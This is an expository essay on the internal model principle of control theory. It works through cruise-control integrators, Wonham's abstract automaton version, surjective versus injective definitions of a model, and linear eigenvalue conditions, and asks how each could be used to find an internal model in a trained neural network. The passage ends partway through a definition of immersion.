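# Structural criteria for recognizing an internal model inside a trained neural network

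## What does it mean to say that a controller contains a model of the outside world?

Control theory is the mathematics of keeping a system on course despite outside disturbances, such as holding a car at a set speed or a reactor at a set temperature. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, informally states one of its central results, the internal model principle: a good controller (the device that does the steering) contains a model of whatever process generates the signals it must track. "Model" here means precisely that part of the controller's state changes from moment to moment by the same rule as the outside process, so anyone who watched only that part could follow what the outside process is doing.

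A related term in artificial intelligence is "world model". *Business World Model* (2026) describes it as an internal model that an AI agent uses to try out courses of action before choosing one, and traces the idea to control theory and cybernetics, the mid-20th-century study of regulation in machines and animals. Researchers want to know whether a given neural network contains such a model. Control theory defines an internal model precisely enough to check for one, and a car on a hill is a simple example of how the definition applies.

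### Cruise control on a hill

In control theory, the car is the plant, the thing to be controlled. The controller is the device that measures the speed and sets the throttle. The regulated error is the gap between the set speed and the actual speed, which the controller must bring to zero. The car doesn't affect the slope of the road, so control theorists treat the slope as the output of an exosystem, an outside system that runs on its own and produces the signals a controller must track or cancel. The plant, controller and exosystem each have a state, which is everything the system carries from one step to the next, and an update, the rule that produces the next state.

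In *Cruise control*, Murray and Åström (2019) simulate a 1,600 kg car traveling at 20 meters per second in fourth gear. On a flat road, it needs 17% of full throttle. The car then reaches a hill that steepens to 4 degrees within a second and stays at that slope.

If a controller opens the throttle in proportion to the present error, the car settles somewhat below the set speed, because the extra throttle it needs lasts only while there is an error. Raising the gain, the factor that multiplies the error, reduces the shortfall but can eventually make the loop unstable. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2020) gives an example in which a one-unit change in the target leaves an error of 0.5 at a gain of 1 and 0.17 at a gain of 5, and the loop becomes unstable at a gain of 8. On early controllers, an operator corrected the remaining error by manually setting a fixed adjustment called the reset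 value. Choosing the right value in advance requires exact knowledge of the system being controlled.

An integrator, a component that keeps a running total z of the error, finds the correction automatically. In the simulation, the throttle equals 0.5 times the present error plus 0.1 times z. The total grows while the car is too slow, shrinks while it is too fast, and stays constant only when the error is zero. Åström and Murray give a short proof that the error must be zero wherever the system settles. Suppose the system has settled, with a constant throttle and a constant error. If the error were not zero, z would keep changing and so would the throttle, which contradicts the supposition. The proof requires the system to reach a steady state, but the plant need not be linear. In the simulation, the speed drops by less than 1 meter per second, and the car is back at its set speed after 20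 seconds.

With Murray and Åström's parameters, holding 20 meters per second on the hill takes a throttle of about 0.69. The stored total must therefore rise from about 1.7 on the flat to about 6.9 on the slope, and stay there. It stays there when the error is zero because the integrator's update then leaves it unchanged.

The exosystem obeys that rule too, because on a hill of constant slope, the slope a moment from now equals the slope now. The lecture notes *Output regulation and internal model principle* likewise represent an unknown constant disturbance as a system whose rate of change is zero. The exosystem is a way of describing the signal and does not imply that the hill computes anything. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) reports that Wonham once called it a "convenient fiction".

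An integrator "models" a constant disturbance only in this limited sense. The number in z is a correction to the throttle, not an angle, and it depends on the car as well as the slope. A 2,000 kg car on the same hill would end with z at about 8.3. The controller shares with the road the rule (stay constant) and, for a given car, each slope has its own settled value of z. This match holds only once the error has gone. While the car is still losing or regaining speed, the error changes z even though the slope is constant.

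### A disturbance that moves

An integrator is not enough on a road that rises and falls at regular intervals, because the correction has to keep changing, while z stays constant when the error is zero. To cancel the effect of such a road completely, a controller needs a part that oscillates at the right frequency even when the error is zero. The lecture notes represent a sinusoidal signal as an exosystem with two state variables, each driving the other. The exosystem's equations determine the frequency, and its starting state determines the amplitude and phase.

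A version in whole numbers makes this easy to check by hand. Take the signal

2, 1, −1, −2, −1, 1, and then 2 again, repeating forever.

The sequence is *A087204* in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). The next term is always the current term minus the previous one, so after 2 and 1 comes 1 − 2 = −1, then −1 − 1 = −2, and so on around the cycle.

The current value alone is not a state for this system. A 1 comes before −1 at one place in the cycle and before 2 at another, so someone who knows only that the signal is at 1 cannot work out what follows. Two numbers suffice. Written as (current, previous), the exosystem passes through

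(2, 1), (1, 2), (−1, 1), (−2, −1), (−1, −2), (1, −1)

and returns to (2, 1). Its update sends any pair (c, p) to (c − p, c). The same update produces other signals from other starting pairs: from (3, 0) it gives 3, 3, 0, −3, −3, 0. The exosystem is the rule, and the starting state selects one signal from the family that the rule can generate.

Suppose this signal disturbs a quantity that should stay at zero, and the controller's only input is the error. To cancel the signal, the controller must repeatedly output −2, −1, 1, 2, 1, −1. As long as it succeeds, its input is always zero, so the changes in its output must come from its own update. Its state must therefore go through a six-step cycle in time with the exosystem. The internal model principle rests on this observation, and the theorems state the conditions under which it holds.

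### From Craik to Francis and Wonham

Engineers were using internal models before they had formulated the principle. Bin, Huang and colleagues (2022) recount in *Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience* that classical feedback theory was well established by the 1930s. It already implied that error feedback alone reduces the final error only when the gain is high, and that adding an internal model eliminates the error at moderate gain. The general idea came from psychology. In a 1943 book, Kenneth Craik described the nervous system as a "calculating machine" that models or parallels external events, and he considered this paralleling the basic feature of thought.

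After Craik's hypothesis about brains, Conant and Ashby (1970) presented a theorem about regulators in general in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, and wrote that it changed the status of model-making "from optional to compulsory". In their setting, a regulator's action and the state of the rest of the system together determine an outcome, and good regulation means minimizing the outcome's entropy, a measure of how much it varies. If a regulator's actions in the same state sometimes lead to one outcome and sometimes to another, shifting probability toward the likelier outcome would lower the entropy, so the regulator is not optimal. All the actions an optimal regulator takes in a given state therefore lead to the same outcome, and a designer can keep one of them and drop the rest. The regulator's action is then a fixed function of the system's state, and Conant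 and Ashby count that function as a model.

Their notion is weaker than the one in the cruise-control example because it doesn't involve time. A cruise controller with a slope sensor and a printed table of throttle settings would count as containing a model, even though nothing inside it evolves as the road does.

In their 1975 paper, *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, Francis and Wonham studied linear systems and controllers that keep working when the system's parameters shift slightly. They proved that any such controller must use feedback of the regulated variable and must contain, inside the feedback loop, a model of the dynamic structure of the outside signals. They called the necessity of these two features the "internal model principle". Hepburn and Wonham, and then Isidori and Byrnes, extended the work to nonlinear systems, and Wonham also gave a version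 for plain sets and functions.

Sontag (2002), in *Adaptation Implies Internal Model*, calls the internal model principle a "mold" for many possible theorems rather than a single theorem. Each theorem has its own technical assumptions, and its conclusion depends on how it defines the class of outside signals and what counts as reproducing them.

### The necessity claim and the definition

The principle combines a claim about control with a definition. The claim is that any system that regulates well must contain a model. By the definition, a system contains a model if it has a part whose state evolves as the exosystem does. This definition can still hold even if the claim fails in a particular case.

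The claim that a controller must contain a model of the outside world fails without extra conditions. Sontag, in *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model*, gives the example of a system that outputs zero whatever signal comes in. Its regulated error is always zero, yet no part of it generates any signal. Francis and Wonham exclude such cases by requiring that regulation survive changes to the plant, whereas Sontag requires that the output react to sudden changes in the input. Sontag's condition suits living cells, which often need to detect a change before returning to normal, better than it suits cruise control, which should ideally hold the speed so steady that the driver never notices a hill. Conant and Ashby's theorem also allows optimal regulators that are not models, but only if they are needlessly complicated.

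A reader commenting on *The internal model principle*, a LessWrong post explaining Wonham's abstract version, objects more bluntly that the theorem appears to assume what it proves. The person replying concedes that this "sounds about right", but says the real content is the further claim that the assumptions hold naturally whenever a controller works. The objection is serious if the principle is read as a discovery about all good controllers, but it barely affects the definition. If the assumptions come close to stating the conclusion, most of the substance was already in the definition.

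Defining a model was the harder part of Conant and Ashby's work. They considered a tabletop replica of Chartres cathedral, a relief map of Switzerland with exaggerated heights, and a subway map on which only the connections are right, and found no natural boundary between models and non-models. They admitted that one could seemingly prove almost any assertion, including the one in their title, by adjusting the definitions. Baltieri and colleagues think that later work still confuses what a model is with the assumptions that guarantee one. They state the two separately, and leave open whether control theorists and cognitive scientists mean the same mathematical object by "internal model".

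For trained networks, the definition is more useful than the theorem. A network that predicts the next number in a sequence has no plant or throttle to control, so a theorem about regulation may not apply to it. But it does have a state and an update rule, which can be compared with those of the process that produced the sequence.

### Trained networks

A neural network consists of simple units, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed factors, called weights, adds the results and usually passes the sum through a fixed curve. The units' outputs on a given input are called activations. A recurrent network feeds some of its activations back in at the next step, and these make up its state in the control theorist's sense. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them little by little, over many examples, to reduce the network's errors. It doesn't assign a meaning to any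 unit, and quite different weights can produce the same behavior. For example, a network of two units, without the curve, can generate the six-step signal. If the units hold the current value c and the previous value p, the weights are 1 and −1 for one unit and 1 and 0 for the other, so the rule "current minus previous" can be read directly from the first unit's weights. If the units hold c + p and p instead, the network can produce exactly the same signal, but the weights are 2 and −3 for one unit and 1 and −1 for the other, and finding the rule takes some algebra. When a network has thousands or millions of units, with curves between them, looking at the weights is not enough to determine what rule it follows.

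Biology provides an encouraging example of an internal model in a system that nobody designed. The bacterium *E. coli* reacts to a change in the concentration of certain chemicals around it and then returns to its usual activity, much as the car returns to its set speed. Sontag analyzes a mathematical model of this behavior with two variables, the concentrations of receptors with and without the chemical attached. Neither variable is an integrator by itself, but their sum is, so the internal model appears in the equations only after one adds them. Binding moves a receptor from one group to the other without changing the total, which leaves the total changing at a rate equal to the regulated error.

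*An Internal Model Principle For Robots* (Weinstein, Alshammari and colleagues, 2024) addresses a similar question about machines. It proves that a condition called sufficiency, which can be verified from inside a robot, makes the robot's internal system mirror the structure of its environment. A trained network is in some ways easier to study than a bacterium, since anyone who has its weights knows its update exactly and can run it as often as they like. It is harder in that its variables have no names, and the right combination of them may be much less obvious than a sum. The theorems define "contains a model" as a relation between two systems, one outside and one inside. Before anyone can look for that relation in a network that nobody designed, it must be stated for any state and any update, without relying on the example of a throttle and a hill.

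## How is the condition stated for any system with states and an update rule?

*Towards an Abstract Internal Model Principle* (Wonham, 1976) treats regulation in terms of abstract automata, which consist only of a set of states and a rule for moving between them. It proves that even in this setting, a feedback regulator must incorporate a dynamic model of its exosystem. It defines feedback and observability using lattice theory, which here means comparing finer and coarser groupings of states. Wonham's 2018 note restates the result with plain sets and functions. This version requires no notion of distance, smoothness or number, so a state can be a pair of integers, a gear position or the activations of a neural network.

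### The whole loop as one system

Wonham combines the exosystem, controller and plant into a total system. The total state x lists the states of all three, and the update α maps each total state to the next. The exosystem's part of the update depends only on the exosystem's own state. The map γ takes a total state and returns the controller's state. The controller should steer the total system into the target set K, which in the standard case consists of the total states with zero regulated error.

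A small controller for the six-step signal 2, 1, −1, −2, −1, 1 makes this concrete. It stores two whole numbers, m and n, and outputs −m. The plant adds this output to the signal and has no state of its own, so the error is the signal's current value minus m. The controller's update sends

(m, n) to (m − n + error, m + error).

Suppose the signal starts at (2, 1), again written as (current, previous), and the controller at (0, 0). The error is 2, so the controller moves to (2, 2) while the signal moves to (1, 2). The error is now −1, so the controller moves to (−1, 1), as does the signal. From then on the error is zero, the controller's update reduces to "current minus previous", and the controller goes through the same cycle in step with the signal.

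The controller catches up with the signal within two steps from any starting point. If m starts between −4 and 4 and n between −2 and 2, they stay in those ranges. The controller then has 45 possible states and the signal has six, giving 270 combined states. The error is zero in 30 of them, but it stays zero only in the six where (m, n) equals the signal's own pair.

### Four assumptions

Wonham assumes internal stability, perfect regulation, error feedback and detectability.

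Internal stability means that the loop settles into a pattern determined by the exosystem alone. Each exosystem state is paired with exactly one total state, called its steady state here, which it shares with no other exosystem state. The steady states follow one another in the same order as the exosystem states. From any starting point, the total system reaches one of the steady states after finitely many steps and remains among them. In the example, the steady state paired with (1, 2) is the total state in which the controller also holds (1, 2), and after two steps the total system can be in only six of its 270 states, all of them steady. Wonham works with finite sets of states and omits the technical details of the infinite case, where a loop may only approach its steady states, as the cruise controller does.

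Perfect regulation means that every steady state lies in K. A state in K need not be a steady state, because a loop can pass through K without staying there. For example, if the signal is at (2, 1) and the controller is at (2, 2), the error is zero. One step later, the signal is at 1 and the controller outputs 0, so the error is 1.

Under error feedback, the controller's next state depends only on its present state whenever the total state is in K. Suppose the example controller holds (1, 2) while the signal is at 1 and may move next to −1 or to 2. The error is zero either way, so the controller moves to (−1, 1), which is wrong if the signal goes to 2. *The internal model principle* explains the name "feedback" by the way a regulator is wired, where the controller's only input is the error, which is zero on the target set.

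The remaining assumption, detectability, is that if the loop starts in two different steady states, the resulting sequences of controller states must differ at some point, so an observer watching only the controller could tell the two apart. *The internal model principle* treats this as a rule about how finely to describe the world. If two steady states always produce identical controller behavior, the difference between them doesn't affect the controller, and one can merge them into a single state. Wonham likewise notes that one could drop the assumption by replacing the exosystem with its "observable factor", the simplified system that results from such merging.

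The argument relies heavily on error feedback, which Wonham shows a designer can derive from robustness instead of assuming. Suppose the other three assumptions hold across a family of altered exosystems, plants and controllers. Suppose also that the family is rich, meaning that the alterations run the exosystem and the plant through all their possible states while the controller's present and next states stay fixed. The controller's next state is then the same whatever the exosystem and the plant are doing, so it can depend only on the controller's present state, which is error feedback. The richness condition is demanding, and Wonham calls it a "final crucial assumption".

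### Three conclusions

Wonham concludes from the four assumptions that the controller has its own update rule on the target set, and that this rule copies the exosystem's without losing any information. The 2018 note omits the proof, but *The internal model principle* gives an informal one that uses little more than the definitions.

To find the controller's own rule, β, take a controller state and any total state in K that contains it. Update the total state, and read off the new controller state. Error feedback guarantees that the answer doesn't depend on which total state one picked. In symbols,

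β(γ(x)) = γ(α(x)) for every x in K.

No other rule satisfies this equation, because each controller state that occurs in K has only one possible successor there. The equation leaves β undetermined for controller states that never occur in K. The 1976 paper assumes there are no such states, while *The internal model principle* instead counts only the states that do occur. In the example, 20 of the 45 controller states occur in K, and β sends each of them from (m, n) to (m − n, m).

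The second conclusion applies this equation to the steady states. The equation holds for them because they all lie in K, and they follow one another exactly as the exosystem states do. Let h be the map that sends each exosystem state to the controller state in its partner. Updating the exosystem and then applying h therefore gives the same result as applying h and then updating the controller with β. A map with this property is a homomorphism. Mathematicians often draw the equality as a commuting diagram, a square with the exosystem's update along the top, the controller's along the bottom and h down both sides, where both routes from the top left corner to the bottom right give the same result.

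The third conclusion is that h is injective, so it loses no information about the exosystem's state. Being a homomorphism does not guarantee this. Suppose h sent two different exosystem states to the same controller state. By error feedback, the controller's next state would also be the same in both cases. The loop would still be in a steady state, so the same argument would apply at every later step. The two steady states would then produce identical sequences of controller states forever, which contradicts detectability.

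### Closure and injectivity on six phases

Closure is the part of this argument that carries over most easily to other systems. A chosen set of variables is closed if their next value depends only on their present value and any stated input. Error feedback is closure of the controller's state within K, with no outside input. Closure is also the condition for a summary of any system to have its own update rule. The test is to group the states by summary and check that all the states in each group move to the same next group.

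The table compares three memories that could accompany the six-step signal. One holds the last two values, another holds only the latest value, and the third holds the last two values but treats a pair and its negative as the same, so (2, 1) and (−2, −1) both count as ±(2, 1).

| Signal (current, previous) | Last two values | Latest value only | Last two values, overall sign dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
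| (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 2 | ±(2, 1) |
| (1, 2) | (1, 2) | 1 | ±(1, 2) |
| (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) | −1 | ±(1, −1) |
| (−2, −1) | (−2, −1) | −2 | ±(2, 1) |
| (−1, −2) | (−1, −2) | −1 | ±(1, 2) |
| (1, −1) | (1, −1) | 1 | ±(1, −1) |
| Closure | yes | no | yes |
| Different phases eventually give different sequences | yes | yes | no |
| Injective | yes | no | no |

The memory of the last two values has every property, because it holds the signal's whole state.

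A memory that holds only the latest value fails closure, because a 1 can be followed by either −1 or 2. A controller with this memory would need outside information to choose between them, and it would have none when the error is zero. The memory does satisfy detectability, because an observer could work out the phase from two consecutive states, though not from one.

The memory without the sign has the opposite defect. It moves from ±(2, 1) to ±(1, 2) to ±(1, −1) and back, so it has a valid update rule. But it completes two cycles for each cycle of the signal, and no amount of watching it would reveal whether the signal was at 2 or −2. The two failures show why Wonham needs both error feedback and detectability to establish injectivity.

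Closure depends only on which state follows which, so a memory could satisfy it either by computing each new value or by copying it from outside.

### Models that are coarser than their object

Whether the memory without the sign contains a model of the signal depends on the definition. The memory uses its own update rule to stay in step with a real regularity in the signal, but it misses part of the signal's state. Wonham's theorem describes a faithful copy, which is a stronger case. Baltieri and colleagues propose a definition that includes the weaker one.

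Baltieri and colleagues say that one system models another if there is a surjective homomorphism from the states of the modeled system to the states of the model. Surjective means that every state of the model corresponds to at least one state of the modeled system. Several states of the modeled system may correspond to the same state of the model. The model's state then shows which group of states the modeled system is in, and the model's update correctly gives the next group. Baltieri and colleagues connect this to coarse-graining and model reduction, in which scientists replace a detailed system with a simpler one that behaves consistently with it. The definition resembles Conant and Ashby's, but it takes account of time. This form applies to systems without inputs, and Baltieri and colleagues also define such maps for systems with continuing inputs.

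By this definition, a model of the six-step signal can have only six, three, two or one states, because a surjective homomorphism turns a six-step cycle into another cycle whose length must divide six. The six-state model is the full copy, and the three-state model is the memory without the sign. The two-state model records only whether the number of steps since the signal was last at 2 is odd or even. The latest-value memory can't be a model of the signal because it takes four different values, and four doesn't divide six.

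The one-state model contains no information about the signal. *The internal model principle* notes that one can always group all the controller's states into one, and all the environment's states into one, so that the two match trivially. Wonham's theorem uses detectability to set how fine the grouping must be. Without such a condition, the definition by Baltieri and colleagues would count the one-state system as a model of every system that has no inputs.

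Wonham's theorem and the 2025 definition both use a map from the world to the controller. In Wonham's theorem, the map must be injective, so the controller contains a complete copy of the exosystem and may have many other states that the copy doesn't use. In the 2025 definition, the map must be surjective, so the controller is a simplified image of the world and may leave out a great deal.

If the map from exosystem states to controller states is both injective and surjective, the controller in steady state and the exosystem are the same system apart from how their states are labeled. The map is automatically surjective if we ignore controller states that never occur once the loop has settled, and detectability makes it injective. Without detectability, the map is still surjective, but several exosystem states may correspond to one controller state. Sontag makes a similar distinction. The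 theorem in that paper establishes only that the internal model can reproduce all the exosystem's signals, and embedding the exosystem itself requires stronger hypotheses. Sontag expects a full nonlinear version to involve quotients, which are systems obtained by merging states.

Whether the map must be injective or surjective can decide whether a trained network counts as having an internal model. A network that follows the signal only up to its sign would fail the injective definition but meet the surjective one. Since any network small enough to study probably leaves out much of its world, the surjective definition seems more useful, as long as whoever applies it also reports how coarse the model is.

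Baltieri and colleagues also point out that the map belongs to the description of the two systems and is not a mechanism in either of them. The controller doesn't compute or consult the map. An outside analyst can use it to see that the workings of the controller reflect those of another system. The term "internal model" suggests a component that one could point to inside the controller, but the mathematics does not guarantee one.

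### Which system does the controller model?

Baltieri and colleagues separate the assumptions behind the theorem so that each can be judged by itself. They consider two of them strong.

One condition is error feedback, which means that the controller's next state doesn't depend on its input once the loop has settled. We can then drop the input and treat the controller as running by itself. This is necessary because the exosystem has no inputs and, by the definition of a model used here, only a system without inputs can model it. But many reasonable controllers violate this condition. Suppose a cruise controller only has to keep a car's speed within a small margin, and gusts of wind keep pushing the car about. The controller must react to the gusts even while the speed is within the margin, or the speed will leave it. Its state therefore keeps depending on its input, although it is regulating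 well.

They find it harder to justify the one-to-one match between exosystem states and steady states of the total system, which they call "hard to motivate in practice". Wonham's version includes the match in internal stability, by requiring that each exosystem state have exactly one corresponding steady state. The match holds when a loop's starting state eventually stops affecting it, which happens after two steps with the example controller and more gradually with the cruise controller. But a controller may well retain information about its own past that is unrelated to the present state of the outside world.

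Suppose the controller in the example also has a two-position switch that never moves and has no effect on the output. The controller cancels the signal as well as before, but each of the six phases now corresponds to two steady states, one for each position of the switch. The signal's phase no longer determines the controller's state, so there is no map h from the exosystem to the controller.

Baltieri and colleagues prove that, even without the one-to-one match, the controller models the full system once the loop has settled. The full system includes the environment, the plant and the controller itself. In the example with the switch, it has 12 steady states, and the controller tracks all of them by tracking the phase of the signal and, trivially, the position of its own switch. Adding the one-to-one match gives the traditional result, because knowing the state of the environment is then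 the same as knowing the state of the full system. Baltieri and colleagues regard the full-system theorem as the stronger of the two, since it needs fewer assumptions. It is also very easy to prove, because if the controller runs by its own rule, reading its state off the state of the full system is already a map of the required kind. This gives some support to the complaint that such theorems assume what they conclude.

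The controller with the switch still seems to contain a model of the signal, which can be found by ignoring the switch and looking only at m and n. This maps the controller's states onto the signal's phases, in the opposite direction from h. Taken literally, the 2025 definition would then make the signal a model of the controller, because the signal is the simpler of the two. To get the expected answer, one must first select part of the controller's state, here the pair (m, n), and apply the definition to that part. The informal statement of the principle already says that only "part of" the controller's state needs to evolve as the outside process does. A trained network with thousands of units almost certainly encodes many things besides any one outside process, so selecting the right part is likely to take most of the effort.

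## What does the condition become for linear and smooth systems?

The state of a neural network is a list of numbers, so the condition can take a more concrete form than it does for plain sets. The simplest case is linear: each new number is a fixed weighted sum of the old ones, and a matrix lists the weights. Let S be the exosystem's matrix, and G the controller's matrix while the regulated error is zero. The map from exosystem states to controller states in Wonham's theorem then becomes a matrix T, and the homomorphism condition becomes

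T S = G T.

The two sides of the equation are the two routes around the commuting diagram. T is injective if the zero state is the only one it sends to zero. The equation has the same form in continuous time, where S and G give rates of change instead of next values.

### A copy inside a larger matrix

The controller states Tw form a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat set through the origin. This set is an invariant subspace of G, meaning that the controller's update never leaves it, because G sends Tw to T(Sw), which is also in the set. A linear controller therefore contains a copy of the exosystem when G has an invariant subspace on which it acts as S does, apart from the relabeling by T.

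For the six-step signal 2, 1, −1, −2, −1, 1, the rows of S are (1, −1) and (1, 0). The characteristic polynomial of S is z² − z + 1, which matches the signal's rule that the next value, minus the current one, plus the previous one, is zero. The roots of this polynomial are the eigenvalues of S, two complex numbers of size 1 at angles of plus and minus 60 degrees. An eigenvalue's size is the factor by which a pattern grows or shrinks at each step, and its angle is how far the pattern turns. This signal therefore keeps the same amplitude and completes a full turn in six steps.

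Every eigenvalue of S must also be an eigenvalue of G. If S multiplies some state v by a number, then G multiplies Tv by the same number, and Tv is not zero because T is injective. When the eigenvalues of S are all different, sharing them is also enough to guarantee a copy. When some repeat, it may not be enough. For example, a system that generates a steadily rising signal has the eigenvalue 1 twice. Two separate integrators do too, but they only hold constant values and can't generate the rise unless one feeds the other.

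Eigenvalues stay the same under a change of variables, so they are useful even when nobody knows what a network's units represent. The two-unit network with weights 2, −3, 1 and −1 also generates the six-step signal. Its weight matrix looks nothing like S, but its characteristic polynomial is again z² − z + 1.

A larger system can also contain a copy of the exosystem. An example is a ring of three units that sends (a, b, d) to (b, d, −a). Two units take over a neighbor's value unchanged, the third takes over a value with its sign flipped, and no unit subtracts one value from another. The ring's eigenvalues are −1 and the two eigenvalues of S. The map T sends the signal's current and previous values, (c, p), to (c, c − p, −p) and satisfies T S = G T. The copy is on the plane where d = b − a, and no unit or pair of units forms it alone. The first unit produces the six-step signal when the ring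 starts at (2, 1, −1), which is on that plane, but alternates between 1 and −1 when the ring starts at (1, −1, 1), which is off it.

In the linear case, one can infer the copy from behavior. Sontag considers a linear system that runs without input and can produce every signal the exosystem produces. Suppose also that in each system, different states produce different signals. Each exosystem state then has exactly one partner in the second system that produces the same signal, and sending each state to its partner defines an injective linear map T. After one step, the two systems still produce the same signal, so their new states are also partners, which means T S = G T. Sontag then extends the result to cases where some of the second system's states produce identical signals.

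### When outside input sustains the state

Many systems stay in step with a signal only because they keep receiving it. Suppose that U reads the incoming signal off the exosystem's state, and that B contains the weights with which this signal enters the network. If the network's state is always Tw, then T must satisfy

T S = G T + B U.

In one example, two units both receive the current value of the six-step signal. The first keeps half its old value and adds the input, while the second stores the input. G then has the eigenvalues ½ and 0, neither of which belongs to S. The equation has exactly one solution, in which the first unit settles at (4p − 2c)/3 and the second at p. The table compares this driven pair with the ring, which receives no input.

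| Signal (current, previous) | Ring of three units | Driven pair |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (2, 1, −1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 2) | (1, −1, −2) | (2, 2) |
| (−1, 1) | (−1, −2, −1) | (2, 1) |
| (−2, −1) | (−2, −1, 1) | (0, −1) |
| (−1, −2) | (−1, 1, 2) | (−2, −2) |
| (1, −1) | (1, 2, 1) | (−2, −1) |

Both maps are injective, so either network's state determines the signal's state. The networks differ when the input stops. If the driven pair is at (2, 2) when its input becomes zero, it moves to (1, 0), then (0.5, 0), then (0.25, 0). The ring receives no input, so it is unaffected.

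If S and G have no eigenvalue in common, the only solution of T S = G T is T = 0, which maps every exosystem state to zero, and the driven equation has exactly one solution for any B and U. If they share an eigenvalue, T S = G T has nonzero solutions, and the driven equation has either none or infinitely many. A nonzero solution of T S = G T may still lose information if G shares only some of the eigenvalues of S. This can't happen with the six-step signal and real weights, because G then has either both of the signal's eigenvalues or neither.

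When all of G's eigenvalues have magnitude below 1, the driven network's state also approaches Tw from any starting point, because the gap between them shrinks under G alone. Bin and colleagues give conditions under which the driven solution is invertible, for a network with one input and as many variables as the exosystem. The exosystem's whole state must be recoverable from the signal over time, the input must be able to move the network to any state, and S and G must share no eigenvalue. Almost any choice of weights meets the last two conditions, so an injective T in the driven equation is weak evidence about the network's own update.

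Control engineers turn such a driven filter into a generator by feeding its own output back into it. If the first unit in the driven pair has value r and the second has value q, the signal's current value is 2q − 1.5r. Replacing the outside input with this expression gives an update that sends (r, q) to (2q − r, 2q − 1.5r). This update has characteristic polynomial z² − z + 1, and the pair now goes through the cycle in the table by itself. Bin and colleagues call a controller component of this type the canonical linear internal model and credit it to Nikiforov. The filter's weights alone don't determine whether it is part of a generator, because that depends on where its input comes from.

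A shared eigenvalue also explains how an internal model removes the error. The earlier controller updates (m, n) to (m − n + error, m + error). If its error input were the six-step signal itself, m would be 6 higher at the start of each new cycle. The state of a settled loop can't grow forever, so its error can't contain any signal of this family. This extends the argument about the integrator in a cruise controller.

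### One copy per regulated output

A controller often has to hold several quantities at their targets at once. According to Bin and colleagues, Francis and Wonham's 1975 paper requires a "suitably reduplicated model" of the outside signals, and the reduplication depends on the number of regulated quantities. *Reduced Order Internal Models in the Frequency Domain* (Laakkonen and Paunonen, 2016) states that a controller with p regulated outputs must contain p copies of the exosystem to tolerate arbitrary small changes to the plant. *The Internal Model Principle for Systems with Unbounded Control and Observation* (2014) proves that p copies are necessary and sufficient for a stabilizing controller, even one with infinitely many state variables.

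In matrix terms, p copies means that G has p independent invariant subspaces and acts as S on each. In *Robust Data-Driven Nash Equilibrium Seeking under Partial-Decision Information*, a paper on controlling groups of machines such as drones, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) build the copies as p identical blocks, each driven by its own component of the error. For constant disturbances, the blocks are integrators. Wang, Li and colleagues note that an inaccurate exosystem matrix generally gives only approximate regulation.

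One copy may not suffice because its wiring fixes the proportions between its outputs. Suppose the six-step signal disturbs two quantities equally, and a controller with one copy subtracts m from both. Both errors are zero if m equals the signal. If the second actuator then becomes 10% stronger, it subtracts 1.1m. The first error is still zero only when m equals the signal, but the second is zero only when m equals the signal divided by 1.1, so no single value works for both. A second copy, driven by the second error, can settle at a different amplitude.

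*Reduced Order Internal Models in Robust Output Regulation* (Paunonen and Pohjolainen, 2013) shows how the number of copies depends on which changes the controller must tolerate. Its example is three identical, unconnected shock absorbers whose positions must follow the same oscillation. One copy is enough if any change alters all three absorbers' responses at that frequency equally. Two copies are enough if the second and third absorbers change together and the first changes separately. If all three can change independently, the controller needs three copies, and it will then also tolerate any connections between the absorbers that leave the loop stable.

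For plants with as many inputs as outputs, the controller needs at least as many copies as there are linearly independent vectors among the control inputs that the allowed plants would require at the given frequency, where each vector has one entry per actuator. Laakkonen and Paunonen prove that some controller achieves this minimum, provided the plants have invertible responses at the relevant frequencies and the original plant can be stabilized. A controller that only has to handle the original plant and one particular component failure needs at most two copies, however many outputs it regulates.

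The linear model of a plant has four matrices. One describes how the plant's state evolves, and the other three describe how inputs enter and how outputs depend on the state and inputs. Paunonen and Pohjolainen prove that the controller needs all p copies even if it only has to tolerate every sufficiently small change of the simplest kind, called rank one, to just one of these matrices. But some changes require no extra copies. When the shock absorbers must hold constant positions, changing their damping doesn't affect where they settle, so one copy still works as long as the loop remains stable.

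A single injective T shows that a trained network contains the exosystem's rule. Whether the network has one copy of that rule or p independent copies matters if someone also claims that it would keep several errors at zero after its plant changed. A network that only predicts a signal has no plant, so a missing second copy is weak evidence about whether it models the signal.

### The signal that the controller must generate

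The controller needs to generate the control input that holds the error at zero, and that input depends on both the plant and the exosystem. This is a more precise form of the earlier requirement that the controller have a copy of the exosystem.

For linear systems, the regulator equations determine this input. Suppose the plant's next state is Ax + Eu + Pw, where x is its present state, u the control input and w the exosystem's state, and suppose the error is Cx − Qw. The equations ask for matrices Π and Γ such that

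Π S = A Π + E Γ + P and C Π = Q.

If the plant's state starts at Πw and the control input is Γw, the first equation implies that the state stays equal to Πw, and the second implies that the error is zero. The first equation is the driven equation with the plant in place of the network. *Output regulation and internal model principle* proves that, for a plant that feedback can stabilize and signals that don't fade, a controller with full information can regulate the error if and only if these equations have a solution.

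Suppose a plant keeps half its state at each step and adds the control input, and its state must follow the six-step signal. The required control input is c/2 − p, where c is the signal's current value and p is its previous value. This input cycles through 0, −1.5, −1.5, 0, 1.5, 1.5. It differs from the signal in amplitude and timing but follows the same rule: each next value is the current value minus the previous one. A linear plant can't introduce a new frequency, so a copy of the exosystem is always adequate in the linear case.

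With a nonlinear plant, a controller can hold the error at zero forever without containing a linear copy of the exosystem. Suppose the error is c² + u, where c is the signal's current value and u is the control input. The controller must then output −4, −1, −1, −4, −1, −1, which repeats every three steps. A ring of three units without the sign flip, sending (a, b, d) to (b, d, a), can generate this sequence if its output is −a. Its eigenvalues are 1 and two numbers of size 1 at plus and minus 120 degrees. None of these is an eigenvalue of S, so the only solution of T S = G T is T = 0.

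What the ring does contain is an immersion. Bin and colleagues define this for smooth systems. In a smooth system, w changes continuously at a rate s(w), and the regulator equations involve functions x(w) and u(w) in place of the matrices Π and Γ. The exosystem together with the required input u(w) is immersed in another system if there is a smooth map τ from exosystem states to states of that system with two properties:

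rate of change of τ(w) = φ(τ(w)) and u(w) = r(τ(w)).

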